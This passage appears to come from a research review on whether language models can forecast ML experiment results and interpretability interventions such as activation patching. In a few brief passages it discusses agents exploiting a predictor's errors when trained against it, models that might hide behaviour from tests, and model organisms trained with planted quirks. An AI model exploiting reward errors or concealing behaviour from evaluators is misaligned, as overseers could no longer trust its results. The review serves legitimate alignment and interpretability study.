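If a predictor could forecast the results of experiments, researchers could skip many runs and the coding and checking they require. Since 2025, several groups have measured how well language models do this. Some use the term "research world model" for a model that predicts the result of a proposed machine-learning experiment from its description or code. The groups tested general-purpose language models, mostly as parts of research agents, and nearly always had them predict benchmark scores. None tested Scientist AI, and a predictor trained the way LawZero proposes might do better or worse.

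### Picking the better of two ideas

The simplest test is to give a model two ideas and ask which will work better. Wen, Si and colleagues built such a test from conference papers in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). Each of its 1,585 pairs has two methods with the same goal, such as two ways of jailbreaking a language model (getting it to ignore its safety rules). The correct answer is the method that won on more of the conference paper's benchmarks.

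GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, got 52% right, even with a search tool that summarized earlier papers. After fine-tuning on 6,000 older pairs, it got 77% right.

GPT-4.1's 52% is hard to interpret because the researchers asked about each pair twice, in both orders, and marked the model wrong if its answer changed. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%. GPT-4.1 may therefore have had some predictive ability that its sensitivity to order concealed, or it may have been guessing consistently, which would score about 50%.

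Human experts did no better. The researchers recruited 25 specialists in language processing and gave them 45 pairs on five topics, one of which was alignment. The majority view of five experts was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the fine-tuned system was right on 29 (64.4%). Picking the best expert on each topic afterward would have raised the experts' score to 27. The system is probably more accurate than a typical expert, but 45 pairs are too few to say by how much.

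A further test used 33 pairs from unpublished projects, each made up of a new prompting method and its baseline. The system got 21 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. A fixed rule, such as always choosing the baseline, might also have done well, but Wen and colleagues do not report a score for one.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, asked models to compare finished programs instead of ideas. AI agents had written the programs for 26 tasks from MLE-bench, a benchmark built from past Kaggle data-science contests. Given the code and a written report on the data, DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better program in 61.5% of 18,438 pairs, and GPT-5.1 in 58.8%. Always choosing the more complex program was right 50.8% of the time. In a separate comparison, removing the data report lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's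 accuracy from 61.3% to 56.7%.

Running the programs and comparing their validation scores, which each program computes on data it has set aside, identified the winner on the final test only 72.2% of the time. The model's predictions took seconds instead of hours and beat a coin toss by about half as much. The model was weaker with longer lists. When it ranked five programs, it put the best one first 31% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

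### Predicting the size of an effect

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models predict the score itself, because choosing the better of two ideas doesn't show how much better it is. Three models proposed and coded 288 changes to working solutions for eight Kaggle tasks, such as identifying dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. The researchers asked for an improvement in half the prompts, and for a plausible change that would make the score worse in the other half. Five models then read each idea, the existing code and the edit, and predicted the new score. The researchers analyzed 269 ideas, after dropping those with failed runs or unusable predictions. To compare tasks, they divided every change in score by σ, the standard deviation of the real score changes on that task.

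They summarized each model's predictions with two numbers, R² and a slope. Both come from a straight line fitted to a plot in which each point is an idea, with its real change on the horizontal axis and its predicted change on the vertical axis. R² is the share of the variation in the predictions that the line accounts for, and it equals the square of the correlation. It is 1 if every point lies on the line and 0 if predictions and results are unrelated. The slope is how much the predicted change rises, on average, when the real change is one unit larger.

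| Model | R² | Slope | Right direction | Top pick's share of the best idea's gain | Average real change when the model predicts +1σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% | 70% | 0.80σ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% | 64% | 0.72σ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% | 62% | 0.68σ |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% | 42% | 0.72σ |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% | 36% | 0.62σ |

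Judging from the published counts, always guessing "worse" would have predicted the right direction a little over half the time, so even the weakest model did better than that.

Bansal and colleagues conclude from the slopes that every model underestimates large changes. For a real improvement of 2σ, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2σ on average. Any forecaster with incomplete information will do this, even a perfectly calibrated one. Suppose each result is the sum of two independent, equally variable parts, and the forecaster can see only one of them. The best prediction is the visible part, and it is right on average. But the largest results mostly occur when both parts are large, so the prediction falls short of them. In this example, the slope of predictions against results and R² are both 0.5.

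Someone deciding what to run needs the reverse, the real change to expect after a given prediction. The last column of the table gives this figure, which is R² divided by the slope. When Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 1σ, the real one averaged about 0.8σ. All five models' predictions were too large by this measure, and a team would need to shrink them by between a fifth and two-fifths before relying on them.

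The claim that Opus 5.5's top pick achieves 70% of the best idea's gain comes from a simple model in which predictions and results both follow bell curves. With a correlation of 0.7 (the square root of 0.49), an idea's result is, on average, 0.7 times as many standard deviations above the mean as its prediction. Among 16 ideas, the highest prediction averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so that idea's result averages 1.24. The best idea's result averages 1.77, and 1.24 is 70% of that.

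This figure is probably too high for a real shortlist, which would contain only ideas that someone expected to work. Their results would vary less than in this dataset, where half the ideas were meant to fail. If the spread were halved and the prediction errors stayed the same size, R² would fall from 0.49 to 0.19 and the top pick's share from 70% to 44%. Accuracy also depended heavily on the task. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 for classifying toxic comments but 0.39 for dog breeds.

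A forecast of an idea's result makes sense only if the result doesn't depend much on who writes the code. To check this, Bansal and colleagues had Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each implement the same 66 ideas. For 58 ideas, the two results were within 0.25σ of each other, and for 25 they were identical. The exceptions were mostly vague ideas, such as adding unspecified extra data, and failed implementations. One program stopped before training finished because the model that wrote it had set its own time limit.

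Each idea ran only once, for at most 15 minutes, so nobody knows how much of the unexplained variation was noise. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the noise. It tests how well models direct research, and one part asks them to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments on four tasks. The models could read the earlier experiments in the same series, with their scores. Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the average change between consecutive earlier scores, so an error of 1 equals that average change.

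Using the last score as the prediction gave an average error of 0.608, and using the best score so far gave 0.561. Rerunning 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds put the lowest achievable error at 0.211, which is the error of a forecaster who knew every experiment's true average. The latest models have closed about half the gap between the last-score rule and this limit, which puts their error near 0.41. The error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. If that trend continued, models would close 90% of the gap by about October 2030.

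### Could the models have seen the answers already?

A model could do well on such tests by remembering results. TasteVal is the best protected against this, because Jaffe and Sherburn wrote new tasks and have not released them. Wen and colleagues made sure every test pair contained at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and they limited the search tool to earlier papers.

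Another problem with published papers is that the proposed method usually beats its rivals, so a model that could tell which method was newer could often guess the winner from that alone. But the fine-tuned system was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea had won, so this shortcut can't explain most of its success.

Prior knowledge is a greater concern in the Kaggle studies. The programs were new, so the models can't have memorized their scores, but the contests are old, and participants often publish what worked. One task in Bansal and colleagues' dataset was to predict which requests for free pizza succeed. One idea for this task was to add a column indicating who gave the pizza, if known, which presumably reveals many of the answers. The score rose by 2.75σ, and Opus 5.5 had predicted a rise of 2.96σ. The model may have inferred the benefit from the column's name or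 recalled it from a discussion of the contest.

### What records of past experiments add

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model predicts better when its prompt includes the results of earlier experiments. The paper used 2,653 records of experiments from nine research settings. The experiments had taken 171,862 hours on H100 graphics processors. Most of them changed how a small language model was trained. Others dealt with training for mathematics or code, or with the speed of a finished model.

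Claude Opus 5 predicted how much each new change would help. The researchers scored its predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order matches the real order and 0 if the two are unrelated. They compared Opus 5 with two standard statistical methods that used the same records. The two columns below cover different sets of experiments.

| Method | With records from the same setting | With records from other settings only |
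|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 without records | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Results of the most similar past experiments | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Ridge regression | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Opus 5 with records | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Records from the same setting helped most. Records from other settings also helped the language model but misled the statistical methods. For example, one experiment tried a variant of the training algorithm Muon in a setting that already used Muon. Similar changes had worked in other settings, so the most similar records suggested an improvement of 0.018. The result was 0.036 worse than before. Opus 5, given the description but no records, had predicted that it would be 0.035 worse.

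In one setting, the researchers repeated the test with 13 language models. The weakest model with records scored higher (0.64) than the strongest model without them (0.62). Letting Opus 5 reason for longer raised its score only from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it records at the lowest reasoning level raised it to 0.89.

A developer can also train a model on the records. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small, 4-billion-parameter model on 497,056 programs and their printed output, including error messages and scores. On 1,700 new programs, its predicted output matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best of the much larger models they tested, which had no such training. The fine-tuned model predicted 78.1% of validation scores to within 5%, compared with 18.6% for the larger model.

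However, copying the score of the most similar past program predicted 55.6% of those scores correctly. The new programs came from the same 17 tasks as the training data, and familiarity with those tasks could explain much of the small model's advantage. An alignment team will often have no comparable archive, because it is measuring something for the first time. It can at least keep the results of failed experiments, as Wang and colleagues recommend.

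### Choosing what to run

The simple model that gave the 70% figure can also be used to estimate how many runs a ranking saves. If the correlation is 0.7, the top-ranked of ten ideas turns out about 1.08 standard deviations above average. To do as well without predictions, a team would have to run four or five random ideas and keep the best. If the correlation is 0.23, roughly what Zheng and colleagues found for short lists of programs, the top pick is 0.35 standard deviations above average, which is less than the 0.56 a team would get by running two random ideas and keeping the better one.

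Zheng and colleagues nevertheless report a large benefit from using predictions inside an agent. At each step, their agent writes ten candidate programs and compares them in pairs, relying on a comparison only when the model's stated confidence is at least 0.7. It then runs the winner and continues from the real result. The agent reached its best performance in a sixth of the time the ordinary agent took, and it outperformed 6% more human contestants. This benefit seems larger than such a weak ranking would justify. The confidence rule may account for some of the difference, but the test covered only five tasks, with three runs each.

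*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller improvement in final scores. On a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, an agent's average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711 when a language model chose which candidates to run. When that model could also run small pilot experiments, the score rose to 0.729, which made the total gain two-thirds larger. Both versions reached the unguided agent's 24-hour performance in about 15 hours.

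Wang and colleagues measured the cost of choosing badly. From each group of 16 experiments, a method picked three, and the researchers compared the best of those three with the best of all 16. They measured gains in bits per byte, which shows how well a language model predicts text. With records only from other settings, the results were as follows:

- Random picks missed 0.0111 of the possible gain.
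- Opus 5's picks without records missed 0.0025.
- Opus 5's picks with records missed 0.0012.

Records thus halved the loss, but the loss was already low. Repeated runs of the same unmodified model varied by 0.003 to 0.006, so the last improvement would rarely matter for a single choice, though it added up over a longer series. When Opus 5 chose three experiments in each of eight rounds, starting with records from other settings raised the best final gain by 11.6%, and starting with records from the same setting raised it by 15.8%. Scoring 16 candidates cost about $6, while a typical experiment cost about $127.

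Ko and colleagues' model can also help an agent fix a program before running it, since it predicts error messages as well as scores. Their agent considered four candidate programs at a time and ran the chosen one only if the prediction was uncertain or indicated a new best score. Across 17 tasks, the best version of this method scored 22.1% higher on average than the agent without predictions. The model might not catch the bug described earlier, in which the code edits a copy of the activations that the network never uses, because such a program finishes normally and prints a believable score.

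Choosing good experiments takes more than accurate forecasts. In TasteVal's main test, models chose experiments and a separate coding model ran them. Opus 5.5 reached the same score as the best human expert with less than half as much compute. But Jaffe and Sherburn noticed that the strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 lacked this habit and rarely repeated an experiment.

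### Predicted results as a training reward

Developers can also use predicted results to train an AI agent. In reinforcement learning, the agent writes several solutions to a task, each solution gets a score, and training makes the better ones more likely. When the solutions are machine-learning programs, scoring them normally means running them. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) had a language model predict most of the scores instead. They trained agents of two sizes and tested them on Kaggle tasks that neither had trained on. Each agent's test score is the average percentage of human contestants it would have beaten.

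| Source of reward | Smaller agent: GPU-hours | Smaller agent: score | Larger agent: GPU-hours | Larger agent: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 7.3 | – | 9.6 |
| Real runs | 883 | 15.2 | 1,174 | 18.8 |
| Predictions only | 269 | 12.9 | 330 | 16.1 |
| Predictions, corrected with some real runs | 286 | 16.4 | 349 | 21.6 |

Predictions alone gave about 70% of the improvement using about 30% of the computing. The corrected version actually ran about 10% of the groups of solutions and did better than training entirely on real runs.

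To explain the correction, Yang and colleagues write the predicted score as

*r̂* = *r* + *b* + *ξ*,

where *r* is the real score, *b* is bias (a systematic error) and *ξ* is random noise. Over a long training run, noise mostly averages out. Bias doesn't, because training keeps pushing the agent toward whatever the predictor overrates. Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the agent can end up from the best possible score, and one term in that limit grows with the square of the largest bias, however long training lasts.

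The real runs reduce both errors. The system compares predicted with real scores to learn a curve that converts one into the other, and it updates the curve throughout training. It also gives more weight to real runs when predictions are less reliable. Without these corrections, mixing the same real and predicted scores gave 13.5 for the smaller agent and 16.8 for the larger one, both lower than training on real runs alone.

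But the curve can correct only errors that depend on the predicted score. Suppose half the programs with a predicted score of 0.9 do score 0.9, and the other half score 0.3 because they use a fashionable technique that the predictor overrates. The curve converts 0.9 to 0.6 for all of them, so the agent still has no reason to prefer the good programs. The proof that bias fades assumes that such errors don't occur.

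Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported this kind of failure in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*. They trained a language model to propose improvements to the training of other language models. Scoring every proposal with a real run could have taken more than a million GPU-hours, so they had GPT-6 Sol predict the gains instead, with records of 100 real experiments in its prompt.

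When those records stayed fixed, the predictions got worse as training went on. GPT-6 Sol correctly judged which of two proposals was better 72% of the time early in training, but only 37% of the time by the end, so the reward favored the worse proposal more often than not. In one case, it predicted that a change to a training algorithm would help, but the change did harm. Training rewarded proposals to make that change, and their share of all proposals for one model family rose from 30% to 79%.

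The proposals had shifted toward the kinds whose gains GPT-6 Sol overestimated, though the model itself had not changed. Similarly, the highest forecast in a long list tends to be an overestimate. The remedy was to stop occasionally, run the proposals with the highest predicted gains, and add their results to the records. With this remedy, accuracy ended at 61%, and the harmful change's share of those proposals fell to 8%.

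With this remedy, and after 200 real experiments, the trained model's proposals improved standard language models by an average of 0.017 bits per byte. GPT-6 Sol's own proposals averaged 0.006, even with 300 experiments in its prompt. But when Lin and colleagues compared the two case by case, the trained model won only 52% of the time, so its higher average came from large gains in a smaller number of cases.

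A laboratory could use a non-agentic predictor as a reward in the same way without breaking consequence invariance, as long as it froze the predictor's weights. The agent being trained would still learn to exploit the predictor's errors. This would be more serious if the predictor were estimating honesty instead of a benchmark score, because a real run might not reveal the errors.

### From predicted scores to probabilities

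Calculating expected information gain requires probabilities, which most of these studies didn't ask for. Wen and colleagues asked for a winner, Bansal and colleagues and TasteVal for a score, and Wang and colleagues for a median. Zheng and colleagues came closest to testing calibration, reporting that their model was right more often when its stated confidence was higher. Ko and colleagues found the same for theirs. But a model can show this pattern and still be badly overconfident, for example if it is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 0.95 and 55% of the time when it is 0.8. None of the studies reports that events given a probability of 0.7 happened about 70% of the time.

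A scaffold could use a predictor's past errors to turn its predictions into probabilities. Suppose Opus 5.5 predicts an improvement of 0.5σ. Based on its record on the Kaggle tasks, the real change should average about 0.4σ, with a standard deviation of about 0.71σ. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of any improvement is about 71%. This method would work only for experiments similar to those in the record.

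It would also give only the overall probability of a result, whereas choosing an informative experiment depends on what each hypothesis predicts. In the earlier example about an unwanted behavior, experiments A and B were equally likely to give a positive result, but A was far more informative because the two explanations predicted very different results for it. A predictor that confused the two experiments would still give the correct overall probability for both, so none of the accuracy tests described here would detect the mistake.

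Testing predictions that assume a particular hypothesis is harder, because researchers usually don't know which hypothesis is true. They could test such predictions on models they have built to work in a known way. They would tell the predictor how the model works, ask it to predict the result of an experiment on the model, and then run the experiment.

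## Can prediction replace experiments in interpretability?

Many interpretability experiments need only one run of a finished network, so running one often takes less compute than querying a large predictor. Prediction is attractive mainly because researchers may want millions of these experiments at once. To avoid running them all, researchers have used the network's gradients to approximate the results, and have trained language models to forecast them. They also use predictions to test whether an explanation of a network is correct.

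### Activation patching and ablation

A language model continues "Paris is the capital of" with "France" and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". Suppose a researcher wants to know where the model represents which city the text is about. They run the model on the Rome text and save its activations. Then they run it on the Paris text but replace the activation of one component, such as layer 12 at the word "Paris", with the saved one. If the model outputs "Italy", that component carried the information. If it still outputs "France", either the component didn't matter or another part of the network compensated for the change.

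Activation patching replaces a component's signal with one the researchers choose. Ablation removes the signal by setting the activation to zero, to its average over many texts, or to its value on a randomly chosen text. Experiment A in the earlier example, which removes an internal direction, is an ablation.

The effect is usually a number. Let *M* measure how strongly the model favors "France" over "Italy", *a* be the original activation and *a*′ the replacement. The effect of patching is then

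Δ = *M*(*a*′) − *M*(*a*).

Every time researchers replace ("patch") activations, they have to run the network again. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, for one prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). At a tenth of a second per run, patching each activation once would take over eight years. Patching every pair would take more than a billion times as long.

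### Estimating every effect from one gradient

Attribution patching, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all these effects together. It relies on the fact that a smooth curve looks straight over a short enough distance. If δ = *a*′ − *a* is the change in activation, then

*M*(*a* + δ) = *M*(*a*) + δ · ∇*M*(*a*) + ½ δᵀ*H*δ + …

Here ∇*M*(*a*) is the gradient, which gives the change in *M* per small change in the activation, and *H* describes how the gradient itself changes. Attribution patching drops everything after the gradient term, which leaves

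Δ ≈ (*a*′ − *a*) · ∇*M*(*a*).

Two ordinary runs supply *a* and *a*′ for every component, and one backward pass supplies every gradient. Three passes therefore replace 2.7 billion runs.

The estimate fails when *M* curves sharply between the two activations. Suppose *M* is 10 times the weight that an attention head (a component that moves information between words) gives to "Paris". The weight is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where *z* is a score inside the head. With the original text, *z* is 6, and patching lowers it to −1. *M* falls from 9.98 to 2.69, so the true effect is −7.29. But *M* is almost flat at *z* = 6, with a slope of 0.0247, so attribution patching estimates the effect as −7 × 0.0247, or −0.17, which is more than forty times too small.

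Kramár and colleagues call this saturation. They describe a second failure, in which a component has two opposing effects that nearly cancel. Suppose the component raises *M* by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

Their improved method, AtP\*, addresses both problems. For saturation, it recalculates the attention weight exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. This gives the right answer in the example above, because *M* is proportional to the weight. For cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the sizes of the estimates. An 80-layer model would need 80 more backward passes, which is still a tiny fraction of the compute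 needed to patch everything.

### Errors from the rest of the network

AtP\* still treats everything after the attention weight as linear. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error comes from how later layers respond to the patch. The curvature at the patched component was almost unrelated to the curvature of the whole network. Correcting only for the component's curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than making no correction.

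They instead calculate the term ½ δᵀ*H*δ for the whole network, which takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass. In the attention example, this changes the estimate only from −0.17 to −0.77, because the patch moves *z* too far for a single correction. Dividing the move into seven equal steps and correcting each one gives −7.42, close to the true −7.29.

The table shows their results on real models. The errors are averages over the five components with the largest true effects, expressed as a share of the range of true effects. In the indirect-object task, the model completes sentences such as "Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to".

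| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18% | 12% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22% | 47% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53% | 51% | 49% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 61% | 57% | 57% |

The correction nearly solves the problem in some cases but barely helps in others. For factual recall, the corrected estimates for the most important components were still off by about half the range.

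*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that a gradient taken halfway between the two activations gives a better estimate than the usual one taken at the original activation. In the attention example, the halfway gradient gives an estimate of −4.91.

Accuracy can also differ greatly between similar models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with real patching in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 in one model and 0.089 in the other, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Checking attribution patching only on the first model would not have revealed that it was inaccurate on the second.

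These errors matter most when researchers use the estimates to decide what to test. In GPT-2, one attention head that detects repeated words ranks 7th by true effect in the indirect-object task, but attribution patching ranks it 27th. A team that tested only the top 20 candidates would have missed it. Zhang and Wang's correction moves it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang also provide a reliability score, which compares the size of the curvature term with the estimate itself. In Pythia-410M, this score flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but doing so meant flagging 40% of all components.

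### Training models to forecast the result

Attribution patching needs access to the network's weights. A language model that had learned to predict the results of interventions could answer in words, including questions for which no formula exists. Li, Guo and colleagues trained models to do this for two kinds of experiment in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026).

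Their patching experiments used facts like the one about Paris, with a short list of possible answers in the prompt. Each experiment patched a block of eight or nine layers at one token. They call the forecasting model the explainer. It received the text, the location and the patched-in activation, which they fed in as if it were a word, and had to predict whether the target model's answer would change and what it would be. In the input-ablation experiments, the target model answered a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "The answer is B", and the explainer had to predict what the target model would answer without the hint.

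The table gives the share of forecasts that were right in both respects, after training on tens of thousands of examples.

| Target model and experiment | Trained copy of the target | Trained other model | Untrained target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, patching | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, patching | 48.6% | 41.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, input ablation | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, input ablation | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

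In each row, the other model is the second of the two in the table.

Training clearly helps, but the untrained scores are a weak baseline for patching. Patching left the answer unchanged in about half the cases, so a model that knew the target's original answer and always predicted no change would score about 50%. The results are more convincing on the simpler question of whether the answer changes. On F1, a measure that balances missed changes against false alarms, always predicting no change would score about 33 out of 100, while the trained copies of Qwen and Llama scored 80 and 78.

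The explainers also made little use of the activation they received. When Li and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen without it, accuracy fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%. Most of Qwen's accuracy must have come from the text and from what it had learned about how such experiments usually turn out.

Even the best of these patching forecasts takes at least as much computation as running the patched network, because the explainer is as large as the target. Running the network also gives the right answer every time. Li and colleagues advise checking such forecasts against real interventions when the stakes are high.

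### Does a model predict itself better than an outsider can?

Li and colleagues attribute part of the success to privileged access, which is information a model has about its own workings that an outside observer lacks. If they are right, an outside predictor such as Scientist AI would start at a disadvantage.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) offers a simpler explanation: a model's activations are already in a form that a copy of the model can use, whereas a different model has to learn to translate them. Li and colleagues also have evidence for this. When they asked Llama-3.1-70B to describe the smaller Llama's activations, its score nearly tripled if they trained a translation layer first.

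That can't explain Qwen's 25-point advantage on input ablation, because those questions contained only text. But a copy of Qwen can easily forecast what Qwen would answer without the hint by answering the question itself. This advantage is real but needn't involve any insight into how the model works.

Other results from 2026 disagree about how large the advantage is:

- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations helped predict its behavior more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones.
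- *Introspective Coupling* (2026), a follow-up to Li and colleagues' work, found that a model trained to explain its earlier behavior came to describe its current behavior better than the behavior it had trained on.
- *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent advantage for a model's own forecasts. The explainer's general ability mattered at least as much.
- *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, cites a finding that models judge how random their own sampling is no better than they judge other models'.

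*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) offers the most relevant comparison because it used behavior that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigators renamed the parameters to a and b. Their automated system collected thousands of such experiments, and they trained models to predict whether a given edit would change the behavior. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each predicted the other's behavior as well as the other model predicted its own.

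I would not treat the question as settled, but the evidence is encouraging for outside predictors.

 

Alignment research may also require a predictor other than the model being studied. If researchers suspect a model of hiding something, they have little reason to trust its predictions of the results of tests that would reveal it.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether reading a model's activations improves an outsider's forecasts. They gave a strong language model the transcript, a proposed edit and one of three tools that turn activations into words or labeled features. None of the tools improved its forecasts over those it made from the transcript alone. The tools' output often included both the cause and the behavior but almost never linked them. For one tool, the output explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

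### Predictions as a test of explanations

Researchers seldom know the true explanation of what a network does, so they can't grade a proposed explanation directly, but they can check its predictions.

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used prediction to grade descriptions of single neurons. One language model wrote a description, such as "city names". Another, the simulator, used only the description to predict how strongly the neuron would activate at each word of a text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. For "She flew from Tokyo to Paris on Monday", the simulator would predict high values at "Tokyo" and "Paris". If the neuron also responded to "Monday", the score would be lower.

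Li and colleagues still use simulation scoring, which their results show can be rough. Reference descriptions from a public database had a correlation of 0.43 with the real activations, slightly lower than the 0.45 for their trained explainer. They also examined 100 of the explainer's descriptions that an automatic judge had marked completely wrong. Only about 27% were the explainer's own mistakes. More than 40% were due to faulty reference descriptions, so a predictor trained on such descriptions would learn their errors too.

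A good simulation score also doesn't show that the neuron affects the model's output. Causal scrubbing, which the nonprofit Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests explanations by changing the model's activations. Suppose a researcher claims that the model's answer depends only on the city in the text. They replace the activations that supposedly carry the city with activations from other texts about the same city, and replace the rest with activations from arbitrary texts. If the claim is right, the answers should stay the same. If they get much worse, the explanation has left something out.

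Zhang and Wang describe several lines of work that now serve this purpose. Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a simple algorithm matches what a network computes. Other researchers have developed statistical tests of whether a circuit reproduces the behavior and contains no unnecessary parts, along with shared benchmarks for comparing methods. Karvonen and colleagues' edits serve a similar purpose for explanations of behavior rather than internal workings. All of these methods compare a prediction with a real measurement, so better predictors would give researchers more predictions to test, but they would still need to run the tests.

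### Details a forecaster might not see

A forecast can also fail because the description of the experiment leaves out something that determines the result. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) shows that the description "ablate this neuron" has this problem.

They studied models judging whether statements are true, with each true statement paired with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. If a neuron's activation is *a* on one statement and *a*′ on its partner, *m* is the midpoint and Δ is *a*′ − *a*, then setting the activation to *v* gives a dose of

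λ = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ.

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false by setting it to the midpoint, and −1 gives it the value from the paired statement. Setting the activation to zero can therefore be a very different experiment depending on how far apart the two values are. If the activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the paired false one, setting it to zero is a dose of −2, which pushes it well past the value for the false statement. If the two values are 3 and 2.8, setting it to zero is a dose of −29.

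The dose also helps explain self-repair, in which other parts of a network seem to compensate for an ablated component. Ahmad and colleagues found that many of these parts were already working against the component before anyone touched it. Ablation weakens what they respond to, so their opposition shrinks and the network seems to recover. For a given part *r*, the contribution to the model's verdict was close to a straight line,

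*E*ᵣ(λ) = ownᵣ + γᵣλ,

where ownᵣ is its contribution at a dose of 0 and γᵣ is how strongly it responds. Of the 81 parts they tested downstream, 68 responded reliably to the dose. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses well, and the network's weights alone gave a fair idea of which parts would respond most.

An effect that earlier researchers considered noisy follows a simple rule, which should make it easier to predict if the experiment's description includes the dose. However, the rule holds only for doses between −1 and 1, and zero ablation often falls far outside that range. Most of the evidence also comes from one true-or-false task.

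A model's training history is harder to include. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have an unusual behavior so they can test interpretability tools on them. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

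Although the models behaved alike, the tools' success at finding the quirk varied widely with the training method. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had worked them into the model's original training data, but otherwise no ranking of the methods held across quirks, tools and types of model. Quirks were usually much harder still to find in 96 further models that had learned them from another model's answers. A forecaster who knew the quirk, how often it appeared and which tool the researchers would use couldn't have predicted whether the tool would work.

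This weakens the earlier suggestion to test a predictor on models that researchers have built to work in a known way. A predictor could learn how interventions turn out in such models and still be wrong about a model that developed deception on its own. The tools in Karvonen and colleagues' study had worked well on models with planted behavior but did not help with natural behavior. A better test would use models trained in several ways and keep at least one training method out of the predictor's data.

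Results carry over between models in some cases. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took a direction that makes one model refuse requests and translated it into another model's activations, using a translation fitted to both models' activations on the same prompts. Across 100 pairs of models, when the prompts were ordinary questions, the translated direction had 54% of the effect of the second model's own refusal direction. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests to the prompts raised this to 102%, while using only math problems gave 2%. A result from one model can therefore predict a result in another, but only if the prompts used to fit the translation cover the behavior in question.

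### How many real interventions are still needed?

Prediction already works as a filter in the search for the few components that matter most. Researchers estimate every component's effect with attribution patching, then measure the top candidates' effects by actually patching them. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, because this second step exposes overestimates but skips components whose estimates were too low. Kramár and colleagues address this by patching random groups of the remaining components and calculating how large a missed effect could still be.

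The number of real tests needed depends heavily on the task. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) measured how many of the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B they had to patch, starting with the largest estimates, to reduce the total error to 1% of the total effect. They had to patch 32 neurons for matching verbs to subjects, 2,416 for indirect objects, and 5,664, or about 40% of the layer, for factual recall.

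They reduced this error by using some of the tests to correct the other estimates. Their method patches a small sample of neurons with both large and small estimates, finds the median error, and shifts every untested estimate by that amount. It uses the remaining tests on the neurons with the largest estimates. With 256 tests per layer, the error was 0.94% for indirect objects and 1.20% for factual recall. A sample of 32 to 64 neurons gave most of the benefit. The sample has to be representative, because when the researchers calculated the correction from the largest estimates instead, the error rose in eight of nine settings.

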